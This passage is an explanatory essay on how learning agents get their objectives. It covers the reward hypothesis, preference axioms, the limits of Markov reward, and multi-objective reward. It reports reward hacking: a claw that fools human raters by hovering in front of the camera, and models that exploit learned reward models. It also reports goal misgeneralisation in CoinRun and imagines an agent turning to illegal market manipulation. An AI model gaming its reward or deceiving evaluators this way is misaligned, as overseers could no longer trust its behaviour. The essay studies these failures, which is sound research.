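# Stating an AI agent's purpose or letting it find one: what signal a learning system needs

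## What does it mean to give an agent a purpose, or to let it find one?

A learning agent is a program that acts, receives a signal from its surroundings, and changes how it acts in response. In almost every such system, people choose a target before the learning begins. The target is a number to raise or lower, such as the points in a game or the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning by trial and error, includes this target in its basic set-up as the reward.

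It is less clear whether people have to supply the target. Animals learn much without a designer, and researchers have built agents that explore and practise with no outside score. Perhaps an agent could find out what to optimise from how its environment responds. If so, how little information could that response contain and still be enough? Everyday words such as "goal" and "feedback" are too loose for this question, because each covers several things that turn out to be distinct when somebody builds the system.

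### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard textbook account, in Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), divides the world into the agent, which makes decisions, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The agent often can't observe the full state, so *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) uses the word "observation" for information about the world that may be incomplete.

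One example is a robot in a building of nine rooms, arranged three by three. It can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, like the grid robot in Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, *Reward Learning*. There is a charger in the south-west room and a mail room in the north-east corner. The battery holds ten units. Each step uses one unit, except that a step spent on the charger fills the battery. The robot stops when the battery reaches zero. It observes only its room number and battery level.

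Nothing in this description gives the robot anything to do. For that a designer has to add a reward function, for instance 1 for entering the mail room and 0 for everything else, with the run ending at the mail room door. The robot's learning rule then works to increase the expected return, which adds up future rewards and usually discounts the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts at the charger. The mail room is four moves away, so the reward arrives on the fourth step and counts for 0.9³, or 0.729. If the robot wastes two steps on the way, the reward counts for 0.59. With γ at 1, both trips score 1, so the reward doesn't favor the shorter one. Sutton and Barto give an exercise on this problem, in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and nothing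 otherwise, does not discount, and finds that the robot never improves. They ask whether the designer has communicated the task. Designers more often give a maze robot −1 for every step before the exit.

An agent can estimate values from rewards. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under its current policy. It equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and outcomes. Value and reward can differ considerably. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A gives a reward of 10, but A's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands next to an edge. Leaving square B gives a reward of 5, but B's value is 5.3 because the agent lands on a square with positive value.

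If the mail robot makes deliveries day after day, the charger room acquires a high value, although the robot gets no reward for charging. Agents routinely learn to seek things this way, without anyone listing them in advance. But these things are only means, since all of the charger's value comes from the reward for delivering mail. The question of whether an agent can find a purpose is about that final reward.

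### Where the reward comes from

Inspecting an agent's environment does not reveal which reward is the right one, although diagrams of the loop make the reward look like another measurement by drawing it as an arrow from environment to agent, next to the arrow for the state. Suppose three people want different things from a robot in the same building. The office manager wants mail runs and uses the reward above. A caretaker who is tired of rescuing stranded robots gives 1 for every step on which the battery is more than half full. A technician who needs to test the shutdown routine gives 1 when the battery reaches zero. The rooms, the battery and the observations are identical in all three cases, but under the caretaker's reward the robot can do no better than stay on the charger permanently, and under the technician's it should avoid the charger altogether.

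Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". In *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains*, Vedaie, Dalal and colleagues (2024) ask who "your" refers to. They conclude that the reward originates outside both agent and environment, with a third party they call the "creator" of the problem. Legg and Hutter (2006) had reached much the same view by a different argument in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They describe reward as "an interpretation of the state of the environment" and say that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. They thought the most accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they treated it as part of the environment for convenience.

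Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to change the rule, because the rule defines the task. Sutton therefore places the making of the reward "formally, in the world", outside the agent's control. Legg and Hutter point out that a perfect agent in control of its own reward would give itself the maximum for ever.

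Animals fit this picture awkwardly, since no designer communicates with them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues therefore split the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal, and the internal environment is everything inside its body except the part that makes decisions. All reward signals come from the internal environment. Food, for example, is an object in the world, but how rewarding it is depends on how hungry the animal is, and the reward signal arises in the brain. On this account, the source of reward is inside the animal or robot but outside the part that learns.

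This contradicts Sutton and Barto less than it seems to (Barto is an author of both works), since in both accounts the learner cannot change the reward rule. The accounts differ on where the rule comes from, and for animals Singh and colleagues attribute it to evolution.

### A signal and its direction

If the mail robot gets no reward, it still observes what happens after each action. When it moves east, the room number changes, unless it was already at the east wall. The battery reading drops, or jumps to ten on the charger. A learning rule can use all of these observations, for example to predict what the next action will bring.

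Such material can be called the *coupling signal*, a nonstandard term for whatever the environment sends back that depends on the agent's actions and that its learning rule can use, whether or not anything marks it as good or bad. A clock on the wall doesn't count, because it ticks the same whatever the robot does. Scuffs the robot leaves on the floor don't count either if no sensor picks them up. Reward is a coupling signal that the learning rule treats as better when there is more of it.

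That addition is the signal's *direction*, the information about which values count as better. A battery reading has no direction, because a larger number isn't necessarily better. The caretaker wants it high, the technician wants it low, and someone trying to slow a lithium battery's ageing might want it near the middle. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment whose messages are the pairs (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). The words are the signal, and the numbers give it direction. Without the numbers, an agent could still learn which of its actions make it warm, but it would have no grounds for preferring them.

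If the robot's task never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A robot that receives 0 and −1 should therefore behave just like one that receives 1 and 0, so the signs of the rewards don't determine what the robot pursues. Multiplying every reward by −1, however, reverses the ranking. If the task can end, adding a constant can also change which policy is best. With 1 added to every reward in the original mail task, walking directly to the mail room returns about 4.2, while sitting on the charger forever returns 10, so the robot does better by staying on the charger.

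The word "coupling" comes from biology. The biologist Humberto Maturana, looking back in *Autopoiesis, structural coupling and cognition*, traces the idea of structural coupling to work on vision and on the organisation of living things that he began in the early 1960s. With Francisco Varela he described an organism as an *autopoietic* system, meaning a network of processes that keeps producing the parts it consists of. An event outside can set off a change in such a system but cannot dictate what the change will be. As *Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela* explains the point, the environment only triggers or selects a change of state, and the system's own structure decides what can act as a trigger in the first place. (A wall is a trigger for a robot with a bump sensor. For a robot without one it is just a place where the room number stops changing.)

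Maturana uses structural coupling to explain why organisms fit their surroundings so well despite being so self-contained. Organism and surroundings keep triggering changes in each other, and the organism survives only as long as its changes let it keep producing itself. After a long enough history the two match, even though nobody specified the match and the organism received no score from the environment for any response.

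Only part of Maturana and Varela's account applies here. According to the editors' preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, they stopped describing living systems in terms of function, purpose, information or transmission, so they would have had little use for the word "signal". Their account is still helpful as a limiting case, in which the response from outside has no direction and any direction comes from the difference between a system that keeps going and one that falls apart.

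### Three senses of "purpose"

"Purpose" can also mean three different things. The *intended purpose* is what the designers want, here delivered mail. The *training objective* is the quantity that the learning process increases, here the discounted count of entries into the mail room. The *acquired goal* is what the trained robot pursues, as shown by its behaviour in new situations.

These could differ. Suppose the run no longer ends when the robot reaches the mail room. The robot can now step in and out of the doorway, collecting a reward of 1 on every second step, while the letters stay in its tray. It does well on the training objective without fulfilling the intended purpose. Or suppose the reward is sound, but the mail room was in the north-east corner in every training run. "Go to the mail room" and "go north-east" would have earned the same reward, so we couldn't tell which goal the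 robot had acquired until somebody moved the mail room. Experiments are needed to find out how often real agents go wrong in these ways.

Even a small error in the training objective can make an agent behave badly. Van Roy describes a world of three states: an ordinary one with reward 0, a halfway state with reward −1, and a prize with a large reward M. The agent has to wait a long time in the ordinary state before it can pass through the halfway state to the prize, and afterwards it goes back to waiting. A designer who knows that the halfway state leads somewhere good might give it a modest reward, say M/20. If the prize is large and the wait long, the best policy under that reward is to reach the halfway state and never leave. The agent's true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst average this world allows. The designer's mistake is to treat the halfway state's value as a means to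 the prize as if it were reward.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote the classic warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles. He also imagines a machine that learns to fight wars from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. People who use such a machine, he writes, "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

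People who quote the sentence tend to shorten it. Van Roy's version keeps Wiener's condition, that we cannot efficiently interfere with the machine, but drops his reason for it, that the action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to step in before it is complete. Much of the argument depends on that reason. If the owner of the bottle factory can check on the line and turn it off, he loses only a few pallets to a badly chosen purpose.

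Wiener worried even about machines whose goals people had set. He had in mind checkers programs that looked back over won and lost games and adjusted the weight they gave to such things as pieces and mobility. People had decided what counted as a win, but after 10 to 20 hours of this the programs could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener judged that their maker no longer had fully effective control over them.

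### Four places an objective can come from

Wiener assumed that somebody gives the agent its purpose. This is one of four arrangements, and the mail robot could run under any of them.

| Source of the objective | What reaches the robot | What settles which way is better |
|---|---|---|
| People state it | Room, battery level, and a reward for entering the mail room | The designer who wrote the reward function |
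| The agent infers it from people | Room, battery level, and evidence of what people prefer, such as their choices between pairs of recorded runs | The people who chose, plus the designer's assumptions about how choices reflect wishes |
| A selection process supplies it | Room, battery level, and a reward from a built-in rule that the robot inherited from earlier robots | Whatever decided which earlier robots left copies |
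| The agent forms it from its own interaction | Room and battery level | Something in the learning rule or in the robot's own construction |

People usually state an agent's objective, and most who do so write a reward, on the hypothesis that any goal can be expressed as one (Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis). Inferring the objective can spare people from writing a reward, but it requires assumptions of its own. In the model that Van Roy presents as a common approach, a person comparing two runs is more likely to choose the one with the larger total reward. The reward is latent, since the learner receives only the choices. If people instead choose the run that looks more promising over the one that has gone better so far, the learner will infer the wrong reward even from honest answers.

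Selection in a simulation has a similar problem, because somebody has to write the fitness function. Singh and colleagues, for example, search for good reward functions by scoring each agent's lifetime with one. A designer who no longer writes the reward may only be stating the agent's purpose in the fitness function instead.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. The robot's learning rule could send it wherever its predictions are still improving, and it would then explore all nine rooms without any outside reward. A person would still have chosen that direction, even though an onlooker might well say the robot had found something to do. A rule that sent the robot wherever its predictions were already perfect would be just as easy to write, and under that rule it might stay in one corner until its battery ran out. Both robots would receive the same coupling signal, but they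 would differ in the direction that a person wrote into the learning rule.

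## Can every purpose be written as a reward?

Designers who write a reward for an agent usually rely on the reward hypothesis, which Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, credits to Richard Sutton and dates to 2004. In Sutton's wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives, called the reward.

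Three terms in this wording restrict how a purpose can be expressed. "Scalar" means the agent gets a single number, so it can't get one score for speed and another for safety. "Cumulative sum" means a high reward at one moment can make up for a low reward at another. "Expected value" means only the average total matters when outcomes depend on chance.

Sutton later co-wrote a paper whose claim is easily mistaken for the first. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their hypothetical example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to understand tides, drive vehicles and persuade people to help, so even this reward might produce general intelligence. Their real example is AlphaZero,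 a program that learned to play Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences without being rewarded for openings.

Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two hypotheses. Sutton's is about which goals a designer can express, while theirs is about which abilities an agent develops while pursuing any one goal. Either could be true without the other. Even if no reward could capture justice, an agent might still become very capable by collecting pebbles. They also suggest that intelligence may emerge under almost any reward. If so, the choice of reward matters less for how capable an agent becomes, but just as much for what it uses its abilities to do.

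### Goals as preferences

Proving or refuting Sutton's hypothesis requires a definition of "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference ranking of histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. The ranking also covers gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, it always yields the preferred gamble. The hypothesis then becomes a mathematical claim that some reward ranks all policies in the same way. The paper concentrates on *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest observation and action.

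Whether such a reward exists depends on five conditions, or axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Pursuing both justice and mercy while refusing to compare them |
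| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring mail to patrols, patrols to charging, and charging to mail |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into both options, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Delivering as much as possible while the average accident rate stays under a limit |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety so important that no number of deliveries justifies the slightest risk |
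| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the gap between them by a number from 0 to 1, fixed for that step | Coming back by a different corridor from the one taken on the way out |

Suppose the mail robot can deliver two letters (A), deliver one letter (B) or injure somebody (C). Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, perhaps a 99.9999% chance of A and otherwise C, be exactly as good as B. A designer who puts safety absolutely first rejects every such gamble, however good the odds, but still prefers two letters to one when there is no risk. No single number can represent that attitude, because however low an injury scores, a gamble with a small enough chance of injury will have a higher average score than delivering one letter safely.

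Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, the first step of a history may reduce how much the rest matters, or even make it irrelevant, but it can't reverse which of two continuations is preferred. Someone who wants the robot to vary its corridors breaks this rule, because they prefer that it return through the north corridor if it went out through the south one, and through the south corridor if it went out through the north.

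Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is one step, h is everything after it, and u is a score whose expected value ranks all histories and gambles as the person does. The formula has the same form as the ordinary return, except that the discount may differ from step to step, so one theorem can cover tasks that end, discounted tasks that never end, and tasks in which only the average reward counts. The reward is unique apart from its scale.

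With only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but in a rather empty sense. The designer can reward each step by the amount it raised the score of the whole history so far. Computing that reward requires remembering everything that has happened, which no real agent or observer can do for long. The fifth axiom removes the need for that memory.

So the theorem gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, but readers still have to judge whether real goals meet them. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often don't. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer whose own preferences are circular.

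A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had proved a family of similar results for a narrower setting, in which the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They keep the first four axioms and add one of three others, each stronger than the last:

- *Memorylessness* lets the agent ignore the past when it compares futures. Each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes later.
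- *Additivity* lets the agent improve each part of a run separately, whatever happened in the other parts. All the multipliers become 1, and what remains is a plain sum of rewards.
- *Path-obliviousness* makes only the start and end states count. The score of a run is then the difference between two numbers, one for each of those states. They suggest that chess and freestyle swimming work this way, while in diving and gymnastics the manner of getting there is the point.

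The two papers agree closely. Bowling and colleagues show that their fifth axiom becomes additivity if the discount is always 1, and memorylessness if the discount may exceed 1. The papers still differ on goals that need a multiplier above 1, which designers hardly ever use. For example, if some step made everything after it count double, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh could represent the goal with a multiplier of 2, but Bowling and colleagues' 2023 theorem would not cover it.

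### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is a single desired policy that depends only on the current state, because the designer can give a reward of +1 for every action that matches the policy and −1 for every other. But people usually want a goal to specify more than the best policy. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't distinguish a robot that sits still from one that walks into the fire.

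Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore study richer tasks. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. The task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, for instance some great, some good and some to avoid;
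- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed length. "Safely reach the goal within thirty steps, or else a halfway point within twenty" is a task of this form.

For each form, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. Their clearest case has two states and two actions. An agent is in one of two rooms, where it can turn left or right, and either turn takes it to the other room. Alice wants the agent to turn left in one room and right in the other, but she doesn't mind which room gets which turn.

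Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The first policy turns left in room one and the second turns right, so both actions are optimal there. By the same argument, both actions are optimal in room two. An agent that takes an optimal action in every room follows an optimal policy, so "left then left" is also optimal, and Alice can't exclude it.

Adding up the rewards shows that she can't even settle for something weaker. Write L₁ and R₁ for the rewards of turning left and right in room one, and L₂ and R₂ for those in room two. One circuit through both rooms then brings:

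- left then right: L₁ + γR₂
- right then left: R₁ + γL₂
- left then left: L₁ + γL₂
- right then right: R₁ + γR₂

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two, whatever the four rewards are. If each acceptable policy scores 10, the unacceptable ones total 20, so they can't both be below 10. No reward can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, even if Alice lets the acceptable ones differ in value. For a similar reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Each direction is acceptable in any square, as long as the agent moves the same way in every other square.

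Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every condition, some sets could not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and rose if Alice also accepted near-optimal policies. The experiment shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but it can't give a rate for real tasks because random sets are a poor guide to what people want.

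In one of the less serious counterexamples, Alice insists on a particular action in a room that the agent never enters, which no reward can enforce. Bowling and colleagues set this case aside because policies that differ only in that room produce identical histories, so nobody who cares about outcomes could prefer one of them. The two-room task is a real exception, which they trace to their fifth axiom, because Alice prefers right after a left turn and left after a right turn.

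### Three repairs and what they cost

Alice can capture the two-room task by including the agent's memory of its last turn in the state. She then gives a reward of 1 whenever a turn differs from the one before. Both acceptable policies collect this reward at every step after the first, and the others never do. Memory also helps capture some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. A designer who strongly dislikes variation wants the agent to choose the number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if it remembers the first number.

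Adding memory quickly increases the number of states. If the mail robot had to remember its last ten actions, with five possible actions each time, it would have to distinguish almost ten million times as many states. Designers avoid this by storing only what matters, for example in a reward machine, which tracks the stages of a task and gives rewards accordingly. Another option is to drop reward and write the task in temporal logic, as a formula about what must always or eventually happen. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a policy ordering that reward machines and temporal logic can express but Markov rewards can't, and another that Markov rewards can express but temporal logic can't. Switching from Markov rewards to temporal logic therefore rules out some goals even though it allows new ones. All of these methods also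 require someone to know first which parts of the past are relevant.

The second repair is to use several rewards. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can single it out. In the two rooms, Alice could count left turns with one reward and right turns with another, and require at least one of each per circuit. That excludes both unacceptable policies. But if she applies the requirement to averages, as is usual when chance is involved, an agent can toss a coin on the first day and then turn only left or only right for ever. Averaged over the coin toss, it makes one turn of each kind per circuit, so it meets the requirement without ever doing what Alice wanted.

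A designer can also rank several rewards in strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if preferences are complete, transitive, independent and memoryless, but not necessarily continuous, they correspond to a list of rewards in which a later entry matters only when the earlier ones tie. Such a list can express "safety first" exactly, but this may be too strict. A delivery robot that put safety first in this way would never leave its charger if doing so raised the chance of an accident by even one in a billion.

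The third repair keeps one main reward and adds a constraint, such as a limit on average harm. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that this can break independence. To apply the idea to the mail robot, suppose a risky run delivers one letter and scores −1 for safety, while a cautious run delivers nothing and scores +1. The robot should deliver as many letters as it can while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. This rules out choosing the risky run for certain but allows an even gamble between the two runs, so the gamble is better. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, and on tails the robot must make a cautious run. Choosing the risky run on heads is now allowed, because the average safety score is exactly 0. It delivers half a letter on average, while the gamble delivers only a quarter, so the risky run is better. The robot's best choice after heads therefore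 depends on what would have happened after tails.

They regard this as a serious defect, and it does look strange for one robot making one choice. It is less strange for a company with a hundred robots and a yearly limit on accidents, because in that case the cautious runs actually happened.

### One number or several

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct reply to Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligence could come from maximising reward but deny that the reward should be a single number, or scalar. Silver and colleagues had argued that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting excludes some reasonable compromises.

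Suppose a robot has three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores and the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and the balanced policy always scores 4. No choice of weights selects the balanced policy, even if the owner wants it. The standard reply is that the owner can toss a coin to choose between the extremes and get 5 for each on average, which beats 4. That works if he wants balance over many runs. If he wants it in every run, a scalar reward can still work, but only if the agent keeps track of both totals and gets its reward at the end, which is the memory repair again and has the same drawback.

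Both sides also claim to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues think multi-objective methods are special cases whose solutions won't carry over to the general problem of maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists cover it too. This is mathematically correct, but the axioms imply that any goal that truly needs several numbers violates at least one condition that many people think a sensible goal should meet.

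Their evidence from biology is mixed. They point out that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, and that no known brain chemical serves as a universal reward. Dopamine mostly signals that a reward was unexpected. The value the brain places on food also changes with hunger, so drives have no fixed exchange rate. But a scalar reward can depend on the animal's state, including its hunger, so a changing exchange rate doesn't rule out a single number.

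The practical argument for keeping objectives separate is stronger. An agent that sees its objectives separately can learn about all of them at once and adjust quickly when its owner changes the weights, whereas an agent that has only seen the total can't tell which part to drop. Separate objectives also let the owner ask which trade-off the agent made when something went wrong. Vamplew and colleagues add that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes everything to make paperclips. These would all be good reasons to keep the objectives separate even if a scalar reward always existed in principle.

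In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take a middle position on the reward hypothesis, asking only that people notice what they give up when they write a reward. They want researchers to drop the other two "dogmas", which are the field's habits of modelling environments rather than agents and of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop.

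They worry most about completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they note that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but a reward puts them all on one scale. They also object that independence rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk, and they recommend that researchers stay open to other languages for goals besides preferences, including constraints and logic.

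### Who supplies the preferences

Both of the main papers go beyond proving that a reward exists and include efficient methods for constructing one. The method of Abel and colleagues takes a description of the environment and the task, sets up a system of linear inequalities, and either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Alice has to know the environment to use it, though. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately while no single reward expresses it in all of them.

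Bowling and colleagues build the reward out of comparisons. Even the mail robot, with nine rooms, ten working battery levels and five actions, has up to 450 combinations of observation and action. Their method requires someone to rank about 900 very short histories, then find, for each history, the gamble between the best and worst histories that is exactly as good. That might take an office manager a few weeks. It would be impractical for a robot with a camera, and even a simple household robot needs a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

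Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about squirrels. We can describe a squirrel as maximising a reward called "survival", but this doesn't explain how the reward works, and an engineer couldn't use it to build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. Designers who guess at a reward risk reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly in a way nobody wanted.

The theorems also take the preferences as given. Bowling and colleagues allow these preferences to belong either to the agent or to a designer who observes more than the agent does, and the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases. The preferences already contain all of the direction, in the sense used earlier, and the theorems only describe when somebody can convert it into a number. The office manager, the caretaker and the technician wanted three different things from the same robot, but their preferences all satisfy the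 five axioms. Each person's preferences can therefore be written as a reward, and the axioms give no reason to choose one over another.

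## Does an agent trained on a stated objective come to pursue it?

Even if the office manager's preferences satisfy all five axioms and she has turned them into a reward for the mail robot, the trained robot may not do what she wanted. This can happen in two unrelated ways.

*Reward hacking* occurs when the training objective differs from the intended purpose and the agent exploits the difference, like the robot that steps in and out of the mail room doorway. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward was correct in every training run, but the agent learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. An example is the robot that still goes north-east after somebody has moved the mail room.

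Anyone who has the reward function can tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by using it to score the bad behaviour. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a reward hacker scores well on the training reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. The doorway robot keeps collecting reward, and the robot in the wrong corner gets none. A better reward function would fix the doorway robot but wouldn't help the other, whose reward function had nothing wrong with it.

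### When the reward misses the purpose

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's preferences. In one of their examples of reward hacking, people watched a robotic claw through a camera and gave feedback on its attempts to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the people rewarded it. Similarly, language models trained on a reward that a second model has learned from human ratings often produce text that scores very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters.

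Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a designer usually can't avoid this by writing a reward that leaves out some things she cares about but gets nothing wrong. They call the reward that the agent trains on a proxy, and they call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

A small example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a delivery by the front corridor is worth 10 to the office manager, a delivery by the back corridor is worth 9 because it disturbs a meeting, and a failed delivery is worth 0. She decides to ignore the difference between corridors, so her proxy gives 10 for any successful delivery and 0 for a failed one. A robot that always takes the front corridor but fails one time in twenty averages 9.5 on both scales. If it switches to the back corridor and never fails, its proxy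 return rises to 10 and its true return falls to 9. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though it never gives a worse outcome a higher score than a better one.

Even a small fall in true return counts as a loss under the definition, so the manager could probably tolerate this one. But the losses could grow. Ngo and colleagues expect correct specification to become harder as agents take more complex actions and get better at finding loopholes. They imagine an agent that is rewarded for making money on the stock market and turns to illegal market manipulation. Researchers have proposed many ways to write better reward functions, but none would have prevented the failure in the next experiment.

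### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent, a neural network that received only the screen image as input, trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

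The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had brought the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not have learned from any number of such levels which of the two the designers meant. "Go right" was apparently easier to learn.

The trained agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if it couldn't see coins and only bumped into them by chance.

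The agent might also have learned "go to the wall". To check, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates the value of each situation. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different goals, neither of them the coin, so even an agent this simple may not have a single acquired goal.

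The remedy in this game was a small change to the training levels. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent kept using location as a guide until they had spread the cheese over quite a large region. In a different maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. It's hard to call that a mistake, because nothing in its training favoured shape over colour.

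In the most instructive case, an agent was rewarded for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. The keys had been a means to the reward, as the charger is for the mail robot, but the agent had come to pursue them for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

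All of this assumes that a failing agent is pursuing a goal, which it might not be. Langosco and colleagues offer a test that compares how probable an agent's path would be under two assumptions. The first is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the probability is averaged over the possible goals. The second is that it followed a fixed rule mapping what it sees to a move, and the probability is averaged over the possible rules. If the first probability is larger, the test classifies the agent as goal-seeking. On sample paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent, and 0.07 for a random path. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in anything larger than a toy world.

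An agent that plans with a model of the world is less likely to blunder as that model improves. Ngo and colleagues observe that if the agent's goal is wrong, a better model also helps it pursue that goal more competently.

The CoinRun demonstration used small networks in games that the researchers had altered to produce the effect. The evidence of goal misgeneralisation in large language models is weaker. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that the model may have acquired the goal of answering whatever people asked. This is plausible, but to demonstrate it clearly, researchers would have to show that the reward was right throughout training, which is much harder for a language model than for a game with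 one coin.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a broader claim than Langosco and colleagues. He thinks people overlook what reward does during training when they conclude that a sufficiently clever trained agent will want reward. Many people draw this conclusion from the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner, who wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, used to believe it too.

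The argument concerns methods that adjust the policy directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which changes the policy after each action by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

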